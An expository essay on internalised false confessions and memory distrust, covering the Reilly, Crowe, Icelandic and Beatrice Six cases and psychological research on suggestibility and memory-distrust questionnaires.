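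The same detectives, using similar methods, persuaded Michael but apparently not his friends. Nothing in the court's account suggests that Treadway doubted his memory, and he probably confessed because he was exhausted and frightened. Temperament may explain part of the difference. But Michael was also grieving for his sister, and he was the only one of the three who had been in the house. He had slept near her room for much of the night, so, like Cope, he couldn't vouch for what he had done during those hours.

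### How the Crowe case ended

A grand jury indicted all three boys in May 1998. That December a California judge excluded Michael's last interview and most of the one before it, because the detectives had led him to expect treatment if he confessed. In January 1999 a laboratory found Stephanie's blood on the red shirt that police had taken from Tuite on the day her family found her. An earlier inspection had missed it. Prosecutors dropped the charges against the boys.

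In 2004 a jury acquitted Tuite of murder but convicted him of voluntary manslaughter. In 2011 a federal appeals panel voted two to one to overturn the conviction because the trial judge had limited the defense's questioning of a prosecution witness. A jury acquitted him at his retrial in 2013, leaving no one convicted of killing Stephanie. The defense had argued that careless police work put the blood on his clothes, and one juror said afterward that there was no evidence he had ever been in the house.

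The families had also sued the police. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit held that the interrogations of Michael and Houser had violated their constitutional rights. The court wrote that anyone who read the transcripts or watched the tapes would see that the detectives' conduct "shocks the conscience." The Crowes settled for $7.25 million in 2011. The next year a California judge found all three boys factually innocent, a rare ruling that goes further than dropping the charges.

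Tuite's acquittal leaves open who killed Stephanie, but it does very little to revive the suspicion of Michael. Apart from his confession, the police had his remark about the doors, a family that had heard no intruder and a dog that had not barked. The confession added no fact about the murder that they could verify. The case for Reilly's innocence doesn't depend on identifying another killer either, because he had almost no time to commit the crime.

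### From memory to inference

Reilly's change shows in the sentence "it really looks like I did it," which is how people talk when they are drawing a conclusion from evidence. Someone who remembered killing his mother the night before would have no reason to say how it looked.

Michael began to change his mind between saying "I didn't do it" and asking "How could I have done this?" His denial came from memory, but when he asked the question he was assuming that he had done the killing and looking for an explanation. The change did not last. He then told McDonough that forgetting such a thing was impossible, and the next day he denied the killing again. By the time he finally said "I think I did it," he had already given his reasons, and none of them was a memory. Johnson quotes another Connecticut suspect, Richard Lapointe, who reasoned in the same way. Lapointe said that if the evidence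 showed he was there and had killed the victim, "then I killed her, but I don't remember being there."

Both teenagers inferred their guilt, but they seem to have treated the details differently. Reilly, by his own later description, repeated suggestions without noticing where they came from, and in his confession he presented some of them as memories. Michael kept careful track of where the details came from. He told Wrisley that he knew only what the detectives had told him, and he said which parts of his story were lies. His source monitoring was working well, and he still came to think he was guilty. A suspect can therefore accept an interrogator's account while knowing where it came from, if he trusts it more than his own memory.

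### Belief and compliance

Both of them may also have been giving the police what they wanted. *Time* described Reilly as anxious to please people in authority and wrote that he confessed "almost obligingly". A tired boy who wanted the officers' approval might have said it looked as if he did it, even if he didn't believe it. But many years later, when he was campaigning for changes in police questioning, Reilly wrote that over hours of interrogation "they convinced me that I had somehow done something I couldn't imagine." He may have remembered the belief as firmer than it was. His hedged words on the tape are better evidence because he wasn't campaigning then. They suggest that he at least half believed he did it, but they don't show how much of the written confession he believed.

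Michael's story about the knife was openly compliant. He told the detectives he was lying because they had offered him two paths and he would "rather die than go to jail." Taken alone, the story would count as a compliant false confession, except that people who confess to escape pressure usually try to be convincing.

His closing words are harder to explain in that way. He may still have been trying to get the help that depended on admitting guilt, but a boy who wanted only that would have done better to stand by his story. Instead he undermined it by telling the detectives that he knew of his guilt only from the evidence, and that he hoped they would find someone else. He had also told a detective who asked about his greatest fear that he was afraid of another person inside him, which would be an odd thing to invent. Most likely, he made up his account of how he killed her while coming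 to believe, with much doubt, that he had. At 25, he said that part of him had started to believe he was guilty, and that he had also wanted the detectives to stop telling him he was lying.

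## How distrust of memory becomes a confession, and how long the belief lasts

Peter Reilly went from denying that he had killed his mother to signing a confession in about a day, and Michael Crowe reached "I think I did it" on his third day of questioning. In *The Role of Memory Distrust in Cases of Internalised False Confession* (2014), Gudjonsson and four co-authors divided this kind of change into five steps: a trigger, plausibility, acceptance, reconstruction and resolution. They offered the sequence as a heuristic model for thinking about cases, and drew it partly from the Icelandic confessions of the 1970s, so those confessions can't be used to test it. The model is useful because it separates the things a suspect has to change his mind about and makes it easier to see how much the questioner does to change it.

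### From doubt to "I must have done it"

The trigger is whatever first makes the suspect distrust his memory. Gudjonsson's examples are an arrest, a conversation with the police, leading questions, and attacks on the suspect's confidence in what he remembers. For Cope and Reilly, it was being told that they had failed a polygraph. At this point the suspect has begun to trust his own memory less and other people's word more, but he hasn't accepted anything about the crime. A questioner can cause this honestly, by asking a heavy drinker how much of the night he remembers. False evidence is probably more effective, because it presents the suspect with an apparent fact that contradicts his memory.

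A man who isn't sure what he did last night can still be sure that he didn't kill anyone. Plausibility comes when the questioner persuades a confused suspect that he could have done it. The more serious the offense, the more persuasion this takes, according to experimental work that Gudjonsson cites. David needed very little help to believe he had taken a purse. To believe he is a murderer, a suspect needs an explanation for both how he could have killed someone and how he could have forgotten it. Reilly's questioners suggested that he might have killed his mother without knowing it. In Crowe's case, the detective's theory of a good Michael and a bad Michael explained both.

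The forgetting needs an explanation because people assume they would remember something so striking if they had done it. This assumption is called the distinctiveness heuristic, and Crowe was using it when he protested that he couldn't fail to remember killing his sister. It is also how you know, without asking anyone, that you have never fallen off a horse at a wedding.

The last clause of that rule is its weak point, because a questioner can leave the rule itself undisputed and only has to convince the suspect that the crime is the sort of thing he might not remember. The psychologist Daniel Schacter, whom Gudjonsson cites, applied the idea of memory distrust syndrome to Reilly's case and said the interrogation led Reilly to distrust and then abandon his memory of being innocent. In Schacter's account, the syndrome can develop when a person finds it plausible that he could forget even a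 violent crime, perhaps because he had been drinking or because he believes in repression, the idea that the mind can bury a memory too horrible to bear.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a suspect's belief in his own guilt can depend on how likely he thinks a killer would be to forget. Suppose that, leaving his memory aside, he thinks there is one chance in a thousand that he committed the murder. The police then present two separate pieces of false evidence, and he thinks each is a hundred times more likely to turn up if he is guilty. If he thinks a killer would have only one chance in a hundred of forgetting, his lack of memory cancels out one of the two pieces, and he should put the chance that he is guilty at about 9%. If he thinks a killer would certainly have blocked it out, his lack of memory is no evidence of innocence, and the same false evidence should raise the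 figure to about 91%.

Real suspects seem to take these steps in a fairly fixed order, though they don't calculate like this. In 2004 Alan Scoboria and colleagues asked people about childhood events: whether such an event could happen to people in general, whether it could have happened to them, whether they believed it had, and whether they remembered it. People who remembered an event generally believed it had happened, and people who believed it had happened generally found it plausible. But many people found an event plausible without believing it had happened to them, or believed it had happened without remembering it.

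A suspect can stop at any of these layers. Peter Hain briefly found it plausible that he had robbed a bank, then remembered that he had no money from it. Crowe reached a doubtful belief in his guilt but never claimed to remember the act. The nesting has exceptions, such as Piaget, who kept his memory of the kidnapper after he stopped believing it. Still, the nesting suggests why a questioner might have more success with "people do block these things out" than with "you remember doing it, don't you?"

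At the next step, acceptance, the suspect stops believing he is innocent and concedes that he may have committed the crime. He typically says, as Cope did, that he must have done it. Like Reilly's "it really looks like I did it", this wording shows that he has inferred his guilt rather than remembered the crime.

A guilty man who really was too drunk to remember would also use the phrase, so it doesn't show that the suspect is innocent. But if the suspect is reasoning only from what detectives have told him, his admission gives them no new evidence. A jury may still count the same evidence twice, once on its own and once as the confession.

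Questioners make suspects more likely to accept the accusation by refusing other answers. Crowe's detectives made a game of forbidding "I don't know", and Stephen Miller's kept rejecting his account. When Miller began to yield, a gentler officer took over from the harsh one. Gudjonsson thinks that most suspects never fully believe they are guilty, even at this stage, but confess because pressure has led them to believe that they may have done it or probably did.

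### Where the story comes from

When a suspect says "I must have done it," detectives usually ask how he did it, what he used and where the weapon is now. Leo and Ofshe call the account that follows an admission the post-admission narrative. A suspect who remembers nothing has to build this account, a step that Gudjonsson and his co-authors call reconstruction. He tries to make sense of what he now supposes he did, often with help from the police or a visit to the scene.

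A suspect who distrusts his memory builds his account of the crime partly by imagining it. When he first pictures himself holding a knife, he can feel the effort and knows that he is imagining. With repetition, the image comes easily and includes the room around him, and people ordinarily take ease and detail as signs that they are remembering. If he has seen photographs of the victim or stood in her hallway, the room he imagines will match the real one. He may then mistake the image for a memory, which is a failure of source monitoring, and the accurate details will make the mistake harder for anyone to notice.

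This can happen to witnesses as well as suspects. In one of the two Icelandic cases, a man whom Gudjonsson calls GJ began to "remember" being at the scene of a killing only after two days of leading questions in court and five hours of confrontation with Albert Skaftason, one of the accused. The court hadn't invited the defense lawyers. When Iceland's Supreme Court later upheld the convictions, it gave weight to GJ's special knowledge of the basement flat where the killing had supposedly taken place, but did not mention that the police had taken him there before his first incriminating statement.

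The legal scholar Brandon Garrett found the same pattern in American cases. He studied 40 false confessions by people later cleared by DNA tests. Gudjonsson reports that in 38 of them, investigators claimed that the suspect had volunteered key details of the crime. They also claimed to have avoided leading questions. An innocent person might have guessed one or two of those details or read them in a newspaper, but most probably came from the police.

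Some of those investigators may have lied, but others could have made an honest mistake. A detective who has spent a night asking about a blue nightgown may sincerely forget that he mentioned it before the suspect did, so he too loses track of where a detail came from. Unless someone recorded the whole interrogation, nobody can check. Garrett's figure may overstate how often false confessions contain correct details, because confessions full of them are more likely to end in a conviction and so to enter his sample. It also doesn't separate suspects who believed what they said from those who were only repeating it.

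Gudjonsson holds that the most credible special knowledge is something the police did not know, such as where the weapon is. Crowe could not say what he had done with the knife. None of the six Icelanders could lead the police to a body.

### Taking it back

Resolution, the last of the five steps, normally comes once the confusion caused by the interrogation has passed. The suspect trusts his memory again and retracts the confession. Recovery seems to take little more than sleep, time, and contact with people who don't think he did it, all of which the police can withhold.

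The authorities can also punish a person for giving up a false belief. A witness in the other Icelandic case, whom Gudjonsson calls SOH, came to believe under pressure that he had seen events connected with a killing. Ten months later he realized that he had not, and withdrew his statement. The authorities accused him of giving false testimony and put him in solitary confinement. He did not return to his earlier belief, but the Supreme Court still used the withdrawn testimony.

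Kassin had already divided the process into five components in 2007. The interrogation leaves the suspect isolated, tired and easily influenced. The police present false evidence as indisputable. The suspect, often with his questioner's help, attributes his missing memory to something like repression. He makes a tentative admission, and then he turns it into a full story using details he has picked up second-hand.

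The two accounts share their middle steps but differ at the start and end. Kassin begins with the suspect's weakened condition and treats false evidence as a separate component, whereas for Gudjonsson an arrest may be enough to trigger the process. Kassin also treats the explanation for forgetting separately, while Gudjonsson's plausibility step covers both the forgetting and the thought that one is capable of the crime. Kassin's account ends at the confession and has no equivalent of Gudjonsson's resolution step. Some of these differences may reflect where they worked, since American police may lawfully lie to suspects about evidence, while Icelandic law in the 1970s forbade it. Kassin's account shows where someone could interrupt the process, and Kassin (2025) and his co-authors accordingly recommend limits on how long the police may hold a suspect and on presenting false evidence.

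### Gudjón Skarphédinsson

One night in late January 1974, an 18-year-old laborer named Gudmundur Einarsson set out to walk about ten kilometers home from a dance hall near Reykjavík and disappeared. The police did not think it suspicious. Ten months later Geirfinnur Einarsson, a construction worker who was no relation, took a phone call at home, drove to the harbor café in Keflavík, left his keys in the ignition and disappeared. This time the local police were suspicious, and rumors soon spread that two men connected with a Reykjavík nightclub called Klúbburinn were responsible.

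In December 1975, after a prison informant talked, the Reykjavík police linked Sævar Ciesielski and his friends to Gudmundur's disappearance. They were already holding Sævar and his girlfriend, Erla Bolladóttir, on suspicion of fraud. According to Drake's *When murder is just a memory* (2017), Erla reported that her interviewer suggested she had witnessed Sævar's involvement. After seven days in custody, Erla, who had an infant daughter at home, named Sævar and his friend Kristján Vidarsson, and the police let her go.

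The police then came back to ask about Geirfinnur. Erla, Sævar and Kristján all named men connected with the nightclub. Four of these men went to prison to await charges. They had ready access to lawyers, none of them confessed, and the police released them in May 1976. Embarrassed by this failure, the investigators turned on the three accusers. In October, Sævar also named his former teacher, Gudjón Skarphédinsson.

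The investigators needed Gudjón, an educated man, for one part of their story, the drive to Keflavík harbor, and they persuaded him that he had been involved. He spent 412 days in solitary confinement and was questioned for about 160 hours, roughly ten times the average for proven American false confessions. According to Gudjonsson, Gudjón never had any independent memory of the crime.

His case shows that a trigger can be a long condition rather than a moment. His former pupil had accused him, and he was alone in a cell in a converted vehicle depot. The authorities gave the suspects high doses of tranquilizers and sleeping tablets over long periods. Karl Schütz, a retired German police commissioner, had also joined the investigation that summer and taught the Icelandic investigators to ask questions out of order to catch people off guard. The technique was meant to confuse suspects, which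 was against Icelandic law.

Gudjón probably found the accusation plausible because other people were confessing to the same crime, whereas Reilly and Crowe had to weigh their memories against a machine or a bloodstain. The police brought him face to face with other suspects five times. If several people say you were in the car with them, and are ruining their own lives by saying so, you may start to suspect that you were there and have forgotten the drive. He couldn't have known that their confessions had come about in much the same way as his. Driving to a harbor is also far more forgettable than killing a man, so the distinctiveness heuristic may have protected him less than it protected Crowe.

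He accepted that he had taken part but did not remember it, so in Scoboria's nested scheme he had reached belief but not memory. The investigators could not confirm the accounts the suspects reconstructed, and when one didn't match the others they often rejected it and pressed for more. The face-to-face meetings were meant to make the accounts agree. Agreement between two people who have compared accounts in front of a detective is much weaker evidence than independent agreement, but the courts treated the confessions as support for one another. In 1980 the Supreme Court convicted Gudjón, Sævar and Kristján of killing Geirfinnur.

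Gudjón's prison diary, like the tapes of Reilly and Crowe, shows his thinking at the time rather than as he later remembered it. He kept it in solitary confinement, where Tryggvi Leifsson, one of those convicted of killing Gudmundur, also kept diaries. Tryggvi's diaries led to the reopening of the affair. In October 2011 his daughter and a television reporter took the three surviving volumes to Gudjonsson in England. Gudjonsson said on film that they warranted a review of the convictions, and within a week the government had set up a working group with him as its consultant. A review commission later relied heavily on both men's diaries and on the psychologists' findings.

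Gudjonsson had met five of the six in prison in the summer of 1976, when he was a young Reykjavík detective doing research on lie detection. As in the Evans case, the expert had also developed the theory, and here he had witnessed part of the history too. The evidence from the diaries and the missing bodies doesn't depend on him, though.

The commission still thought it unlikely that so many people would confess to the killings in similar ways unless they were responsible. Gudjonsson answered that about 30% of Drizin and Leo's 125 proven false confessions came from cases with more than one false confessor. Once the police have one false confession, they can use it to get another, so a second confession is much weaker evidence of guilt than it appears.

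On September 27, 2018, the Supreme Court acquitted all five men over the two disappearances. Sævar and Tryggvi had died by then. The court did not analyze what had gone wrong, which Gudjonsson regretted, so it did not rule on whether distrust of memory produced the men's confessions. Althingi then passed a law, *Lög um heimild til að greiða bætur vegna dóms Hæstaréttar* (2019), that allowed the government to compensate the men or their surviving spouses and children, partly according to how long each man had been locked up.

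The law covered only those acquitted, which left out Erla Bolladóttir. She had been convicted of perjury for naming the innocent men from the nightclub, and the commission had refused to send her conviction back to the court. Gudjonsson objects that the commission ignored the unrecorded interviews before her accusation, including three visits to a remand prison totaling about eleven hours. In December 2022 the government apologized for the eight months she had spent in solitary confinement and paid her about €210,000, but the apology did not overturn her conviction. The police had also charged Sævar and Kristján with perjury for naming the same men, and Gudjonsson wrote in 2021 that the courts had still not quashed the perjury convictions. He thought this left Erla in particular with the blame.

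### Whether the belief is really internalized

Ofshe and Leo think that interrogation almost never leads a suspect to internalize a belief in his guilt, that is, to make it his own. They call the change "temporary, inherently unstable, and situationally adaptive", meaning that the belief suits the interrogation room but does not last outside it. A suspect cut off from everyone except people who are certain of his guilt adopts the view that makes sense there. Cope believed in his guilt for some hours and had doubts by the next morning.

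Gudjonsson agrees with most of this. He concluded that most internalized false confessions resolve within hours, and he accepts that most involve a change of belief rather than a stable false memory. Erla told an interviewer in 2017 that deep down she had known it didn't happen, which is consistent with Ofshe and Leo's view, although she was looking back after forty years.

Gudjonsson disagrees with Ofshe and Leo about the exceptions. He says that some beliefs have lasted for months or even years, and he points out that Ofshe and Leo were writing about "ordinary police interrogation". Gudjón's 412 days in solitary confinement were not ordinary. Ofshe and Leo's claim could still hold if a belief adapted to a situation lasts as long as the situation does, and Gudjón's situation went on for a very long time. That may be true of him. Showing that they are wrong about the exceptions would require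 a person who kept believing after the pressure had stopped.

Gudjonsson also cites experiments by Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter as evidence that highly suggestive interviews can produce rich false memories of committing a crime. The experiments are much less useful for judging how long the belief lasts, since a study that runs for a few weeks can't show what someone will believe in ten years.

The known real-life cases probably make false beliefs in one's own guilt look more short-lived than they are, though nobody can say by how much. Researchers usually learn of a false confession because the person who made it took it back and protested. Someone who went on believing in his guilt would have no reason to protest, appeal or ask for a DNA test, so he would serve his sentence and be recorded as a guilty man who had confessed.

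### The Beatrice Six

In 1985 someone raped and murdered Helen Wilson, 68, in Beatrice, Nebraska, and left blood and semen behind. Four years later the police arrested six people. The journalist Rachel Aviv, who wrote about them for the *New Yorker*, described the investigation in a WVTF interview, *After DNA Exoneration, The Beatrice Six Share False Memories Of Murder* (2017).

A 17-year-old informant claimed that JoAnn Taylor and her friend Joseph White had boasted of the killing. Taylor said she drank a lot and didn't remember much. The detectives kept pressing her, told her details of the crime and showed her pictures of it. Aviv writes that Taylor eventually trusted their version of events more than her own memory, which is close to Gudjonsson's definition of memory distrust syndrome.

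A second informant led the police to Debra Shelden. They told her to go back to her cell and dream to recover her memories. She dreamed that a friend of her husband's named James Dean had been there, and the police arrested him. Dean eventually dreamed that Kathy Gonzalez had been there, and the police immediately arrested her.

The idea behind this came from Wayne Price, a psychologist whom the local police had deputized. He believed that memories too traumatic to face would surface if a person napped or let her mind wander. Many therapists at the time agreed, but researchers have since largely discredited the theory. According to Just Future's blog post *28 million award for Beatrice 6*, Price had earlier given therapy to two of the young women. He reportedly reassured the suspects that they could not remember the crime because they had repressed it, and he later helped them reconstruct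 the details.

Price gave the suspects an explanation for forgetting, backed by a psychologist's authority, and a method for filling the gap in their memory. He did not need to answer the objection that they would remember a murder, because his theory predicted that they would forget it. Dreams are also unusually good at producing images that seem to come from nowhere. Someone who imagines a scene at a detective's request may remember the request, but someone who wakes up with an image has no such reminder of its source.

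White never confessed, and he fought for the DNA tests that eventually cleared all six in 2008 and 2009. By then several of the others had believed for years that they were guilty, though accounts differ on how many. UC Irvine's *False memories led to guilt admissions in 1989 Nebraska murder* (2017) reports that five came to believe this during the interrogations and that two could still vividly recall their false memories decades later. Aviv counted three with vivid memories involving several senses, and two who, when she wrote, still struggled to believe that they were innocent. The numbers may differ because belief and memory are distinct and people lose them at different times. By either account, some of the beliefs lasted far longer than Ofshe and Leo's description allows.

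They could fairly reply that ordinary police interrogation doesn't include a psychologist who sends suspects to their cells to dream. Prison could also have kept the belief going. Five of the six had accepted plea deals, so the people around them had little reason to question their guilt, and a prisoner who wants to show remorse has to keep going over what she did. But two of them were still struggling with the belief long after the pressure to confess had ended, and even after DNA had removed every reason for thinking they were guilty.

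They may differ from Crowe in that their confessions went past belief and became memories. Crowe said he was guilty because of the evidence, so he had no reason to keep believing it once he learned that there had been no blood in his room. A person who believes she is guilty because she can see the room and feel the victim still has those memories after a laboratory report contradicts them. To accept that she is innocent, she has to distrust her memory a second time. Years after her exoneration, Taylor could still feel the pillow that she had once believed she used to smother Helen Wilson.

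## Measuring distrust of memory

Case histories can show that a suspect lost trust in his memory and then accused himself, but they are much less useful for testing whether distrust makes people easier to mislead, because a distrustful suspect who never confesses rarely becomes a case history. Psychologists have therefore measured distrust in hundreds of volunteers and then tried to mislead them. The results are mixed and seem to depend on which kind of distrust the researchers measured.

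### Two questionnaires

Larry Squire and two colleagues published the older questionnaire, the Squire Subjective Memory Questionnaire, in 1979 to study how depressed patients receiving electroconvulsive therapy judged their own memories. Respondents rate themselves from −4 to +4 on 18 items, such as their ability to remember names and faces or things that happened more than a year ago. Totals run from −72 to +72, and a low score means distrust. Originally −4 meant "worse than ever before" and +4 meant "better than ever before", which suited patients in the middle of a treatment. Saskia van Bergen and her colleagues, who adapted the questionnaire for research on memory distrust, relabeled the ends "disastrous" and "perfect". *Assessing trait memory distrust* (van Bergen, Brands and colleagues, 2010) found it reliable enough to use as a screening tool.

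Nash and colleagues pointed out that all 18 items concern forgetting. Someone who remembers a great deal but suspects that much of it never happened could therefore get an excellent score. Nash and colleagues wrote the Memory Distrust Scale to cover this doubt about whether remembered events happened. People rate its 20 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals range from 20 to 140, and higher scores mean more distrust. One statement is "I could be easily persuaded that an event I remember is impossible." Another is that if somebody contradicts your recollection, they are probably correct.

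Among 403 British adults, scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of −0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The correlation is negative only because the questionnaires are scored in opposite directions. People who worry about forgetting tend to worry about false memories too, but many have only one of these worries. Scores on the new scale were fairly stable. When 111 people took it again after about three weeks, the correlation with their first scores was 0.83, and among 55 who came back after 19 months it was 0.66.

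Average scores in the two British samples were 61 and 63. Nash and colleagues write that about a third of people scored above the scale's midpoint of 80, which is the score of someone who neither agrees nor disagrees with any of the statements. That is hard to reconcile with the averages, because only about a fifth of people would score above 80 if the scores followed a bell curve. Mild distrust is common whichever proportion is right.

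Nearly all the scale's statements are about doubting something you remember, so it would probably have worked better on Michael Crowe, who had a memory to doubt, than on David, who remembered little of the night of the supposed theft. A drinker who knows he has blackouts but trusts what he does remember could score low for distrust on this scale and still be the kind of suspect Gudjonsson and MacKeith described in 1982.

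### Yield, Shift and delayed suggestibility

Researchers usually use the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, a test rather than a questionnaire, to measure how easily people accept suggestions. The tester reads out a short story and asks the person to repeat as much as they can. In the version most relevant here, the tester waits 40 to 50 minutes and then asks 20 questions about the story. Five are neutral, and 15 are leading questions, which imply something that wasn't in the story. Yield 1 is the number of leading questions the person accepts. The tester then tells the person that they have made several mistakes and should try to do better, and asks all 20 questions again. Yield 2 is the number of leading questions the person accepts this time. Shift is the number of the 20 answers that the person changes. The total suggestibility score is Yield 1 plus Shift, with a maximum of 35.

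A week later the tester asks the person to recall the story again, without asking leading questions. Delayed suggestibility is the amount of material from the earlier leading questions that appears in this account. Anything in the account that came from neither the story nor the questions counts as confabulation.

Suppose the story is about a man who finds a lost dog beside a canal, and one leading question is whether the dog's collar was red or blue, although the story didn't mention a collar. A woman taking the test says "red" and accepts three other leading questions, so her Yield 1 is 4. After the criticism, she drops one of those four answers but accepts three leading questions that she had rejected before, so her Yield 2 is 6. Those four changes, plus two changed answers to neutral questions, make her Shift 6 and her total 10. A week later she says that the dog had a red collar and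 that it was raining. The collar adds a point to her delayed suggestibility score. The rain is a confabulation because nobody had mentioned it.

Her Shift score includes the wrong answer she dropped because Shift measures how much criticism unsettles people, even when they change an answer for the better.

Testers can also record how a person rejects a leading question. "The story didn't mention a collar" is a stronger answer than a plain "no" because it shows the person has noticed that the detail comes from the questioner. People who answer "I don't know" haven't accepted the suggestion, but Gudjonsson's research links that answer to greater vulnerability. The detectives who questioned Crowe forbade him to give it.

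### The Italian study

Gudjonsson had reason to expect that distrust of memory would correlate with Yield. When he first studied the test in the 1980s, people who were less confident in their answers accepted more leading questions, but confidence had no clear relationship with Shift. He took this to mean that Yield depends more on a lasting distrust of memory and Shift more on a temporary state caused by pressure.

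In a study published in 2026, Gudjonsson and colleagues gave 229 Italian adults the suggestibility test and both questionnaires. These are the main correlations:

| | Memory Distrust Scale | Squire questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Yield 1 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Yield 2 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| Shift | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Delayed suggestibility | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Confabulation, first recall | 0.13 | −0.07 |
| Confabulation, a week later | 0.20 | 0.03 |
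| Amount recalled at first | −0.20 | 0.26 |

People accepted more leading questions if they feared false memories, but not if they feared forgetting. The effects are modest. With a correlation of 0.34, differences in distrust account for about 11% of the differences in Yield 1. In their discussion, the researchers treat confabulation in both recalls as related to the Memory Distrust Scale, but only the correlation after a week was statistically significant.

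The result for delayed suggestibility is the most relevant to confessions. During the questioning, a person may say the collar was red to be agreeable. A week later, when nobody is suggesting anything, she has less reason to mention a collar unless she has come to believe it was part of the story. The study also included a questionnaire on compliance, the tendency to give in to others to please them or avoid conflict. Compliant people scored higher on both measures of Yield, but the correlation between compliance and delayed suggestibility was −0.03. That is roughly what you would expect if compliant and internalized false confessions have different causes.

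The finding about Shift is less certain. People who thought they were forgetful changed more of their answers, and that correlation was significant while the one for the Memory Distrust Scale was not. But once you allow for the opposite scoring, the two correlations are 0.21 and 0.10, and in a sample of 229 a difference of that size could easily be chance. (The differences for Yield and delayed suggestibility are much too large to be explained by chance.) The finding also doesn't fit well with Gudjonsson's idea that lasting distrust goes with Yield, since the Squire questionnaire is also supposed to measure lasting distrust but correlated only with Shift.

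The version of the questionnaire might help explain why its correlation with the other one was only −0.16 in Italy, compared with nearly −0.5 in Britain. The Italian researchers describe the ends of its scale as "worse than ever before" and "better than ever before", as in the 1979 original, so a man whose memory has always been terrible could truthfully give himself a zero.

The Memory Distrust Scale also partly overlaps with what it is supposed to predict. Several of its statements are about believing other people rather than yourself, and accepting a leading question is a way of believing someone else. When Nash and colleagues analyzed the scale, four of the statements about other people formed their own cluster, although the researchers chose to treat the scale as measuring one thing. A useful check would be whether the correlation with Yield survives without those four.

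### Does the distrust do anything?

People may distrust their memory because it is poor. In the Italian study, people with more distrust of either kind recalled less of the story. If poor memory leads people both to distrust it and to accept suggestions, the distrust itself may have no effect on whether they accept them. The Memory Distrust Scale still predicted Yield after the researchers controlled for recall, but recall of one short story is a rough measure of memory.

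Studies that measure both distrust and memory errors by self-report can't settle whether distrustful people make more errors, because people who think their memory is unreliable are likely to say so on both questionnaires. Zhang, Otgaar and Wang (2022), in *Memory distrust is related to memory errors*, used such self-reports in samples of 280 and 77 people. Those with more distrust reported more false memories and more memories they had stopped believing. Nash and colleagues partly addressed the problem by asking 394 people to describe eight childhood events and, two weeks later, giving them the distrust questionnaires in what looked like a separate study. People who scored higher on the Memory Distrust Scale had been a little less sure that their events had happened.

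Van Bergen and her colleagues found conflicting evidence on whether people who distrust their memories are easier to mislead. In *Memory distrust and acceptance of misinformation*, van Bergen, Horselenberg and colleagues (2010) showed people film of an armed robbery and took down their descriptions of it. Either a day or two weeks later, they gave each person the statement back with five false details added. People who distrusted their memories accepted more of the false details. The procedure closely resembles a witness checking a statement that a police officer has written up. But a year earlier, van Bergen, Jelicic and Merckelbach had found no relationship between scores on the Squire questionnaire and Yield or Shift on the suggestibility test.

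Creating distrust is a better way to find out whether it has an effect. If researchers persuade a random half of their volunteers that their memories are poor, the two halves will still have equally good memories on average, so any difference in suggestibility must come from the doubt. *Memory distrust and suggestibility* (Dudek and Polczyk, 2024) reports two experiments that did this. It is a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected any data, which makes it harder to leave a disappointing result unpublished. One experiment, with 306 people, tested whether misinformation distorted their memories. The other, with 316, used a computerized version of the suggestibility test. Suggestions misled people, as usual, but neither existing nor induced distrust made them more likely to give in overall.

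The one exception came in the second experiment, where people whom the researchers had led to doubt their memories were more suggestible if they noticed that a question conflicted with the story. An effect of distrust ought to appear here, because only someone who has both versions in mind has to decide which to trust, as Peter Reilly did after his polygraph. A volunteer who never noticed what the story said may accept a suggestion because she has nothing to compare it with. But Dudek and Polczyk describe the relationship as marginal, and they found nothing similar in their other experiment.

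*Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, a registered report published in 2025, again found no evidence that distrust of memory, whether lasting or induced, makes imagined events more convincing. In the study, 279 people rated how confident they were that various childhood events had happened to them, imagined three of the events, and rated them again. The researchers made half of the participants doubt their memories, and gave some participants cues that should have helped them tell imagined events from real ones. Van Bergen and Jelicic had already obtained a similar result with students, after criticizing their memories of childhood and asking whether they might have had a concussion.

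These failures conflict less with the Italian study than they seem to. In their 2024 report, Dudek and Polczyk measured existing distrust as fear of forgetting, which was also unrelated to Yield in Italy. Perhaps researchers spent fifteen years measuring the wrong worry about memory, but that doesn't explain why induced doubt had so little effect. So far, the evidence for the other worry comes mainly from one non-experimental study.

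Fear of false memories might protect people in some circumstances. In *The effects of memory distrust toward commission and omission on recollection-belief correspondence*, Zhang, Otgaar and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which people had to say whether they had seen an item before. In one, people with high scores on the Memory Distrust Scale needed less evidence than others to say yes. In the other, which offered money for accuracy and showed people another participant's supposed opinion, they needed more, as if to compensate for a weakness they knew they had. Zhang and colleagues planned an experiment with 456 people to separate fear of false memories from fear of forgetting, by telling some that they tended to remember things falsely and others that they tended to forget. They expected the first group to become more cautious and the second to become more willing to say they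 had seen something they hadn't. If they are right, a detective does more harm by telling a suspect that he has forgotten something than by telling him that he is imagining things.

### The computer crash

The best-known experiment on internalized confessions did not measure memory distrust. In Kassin and Kiechel's *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996), students typed letters that another person read aloud, after being warned not to touch the ALT key. The computer crashed, and the experimenter falsely accused them of hitting the key. All of them denied it at first. For some students, the reader, who was secretly working with the researchers, claimed to have seen them do it. Overall, 69% signed a confession, 28% came to believe they had hit the key, and 9% invented details of how it happened. Every student who had been typing fast and faced the false witness signed. When later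 researchers made the accusation less plausible, the share who confessed fell from 59% to 13%.

Most people who signed evidently did not believe what they were signing, and most who did believe it invented no details. In Scoboria's work on childhood events, belief was likewise more common than memory. The fall to 13% supports Gudjonsson's view that a suspect must find an accusation plausible before accepting it.

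However, it takes very little distrust of memory to believe you have hit the wrong key. People often do so without noticing, so not remembering it is almost no evidence that it didn't happen. Russano and colleagues (2005) describe the "crime" in this experiment as an accident. Horselenberg and colleagues threatened students with the loss of 80% of their pay and got similar results, but that penalty is still far less serious than going to prison for killing your mother.

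Those students' suggestibility and compliance scores did not predict who would confess, and another team using the crash found no link with compliance. Otgaar, Schell-Leugers and colleagues (2021) combined the available experiments and field studies in *The link between suggestibility, compliance, and false confessions*. They concluded that highly suggestible people are more likely to confess falsely, with a weaker relationship for compliance. These links appear in the combined evidence but not in every experiment, so they are probably real but not very strong, at least under laboratory conditions.

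### From volunteers to suspects

The Italian volunteers' average score on the Memory Distrust Scale was about 56, well below 80, so as a group they tended to trust their memories. The researchers had also excluded people who recalled unusually little of the story, and these might have been the most interesting participants. A correlation among people with mild distrust can't show what happens when distrust is as severe as in the syndrome.

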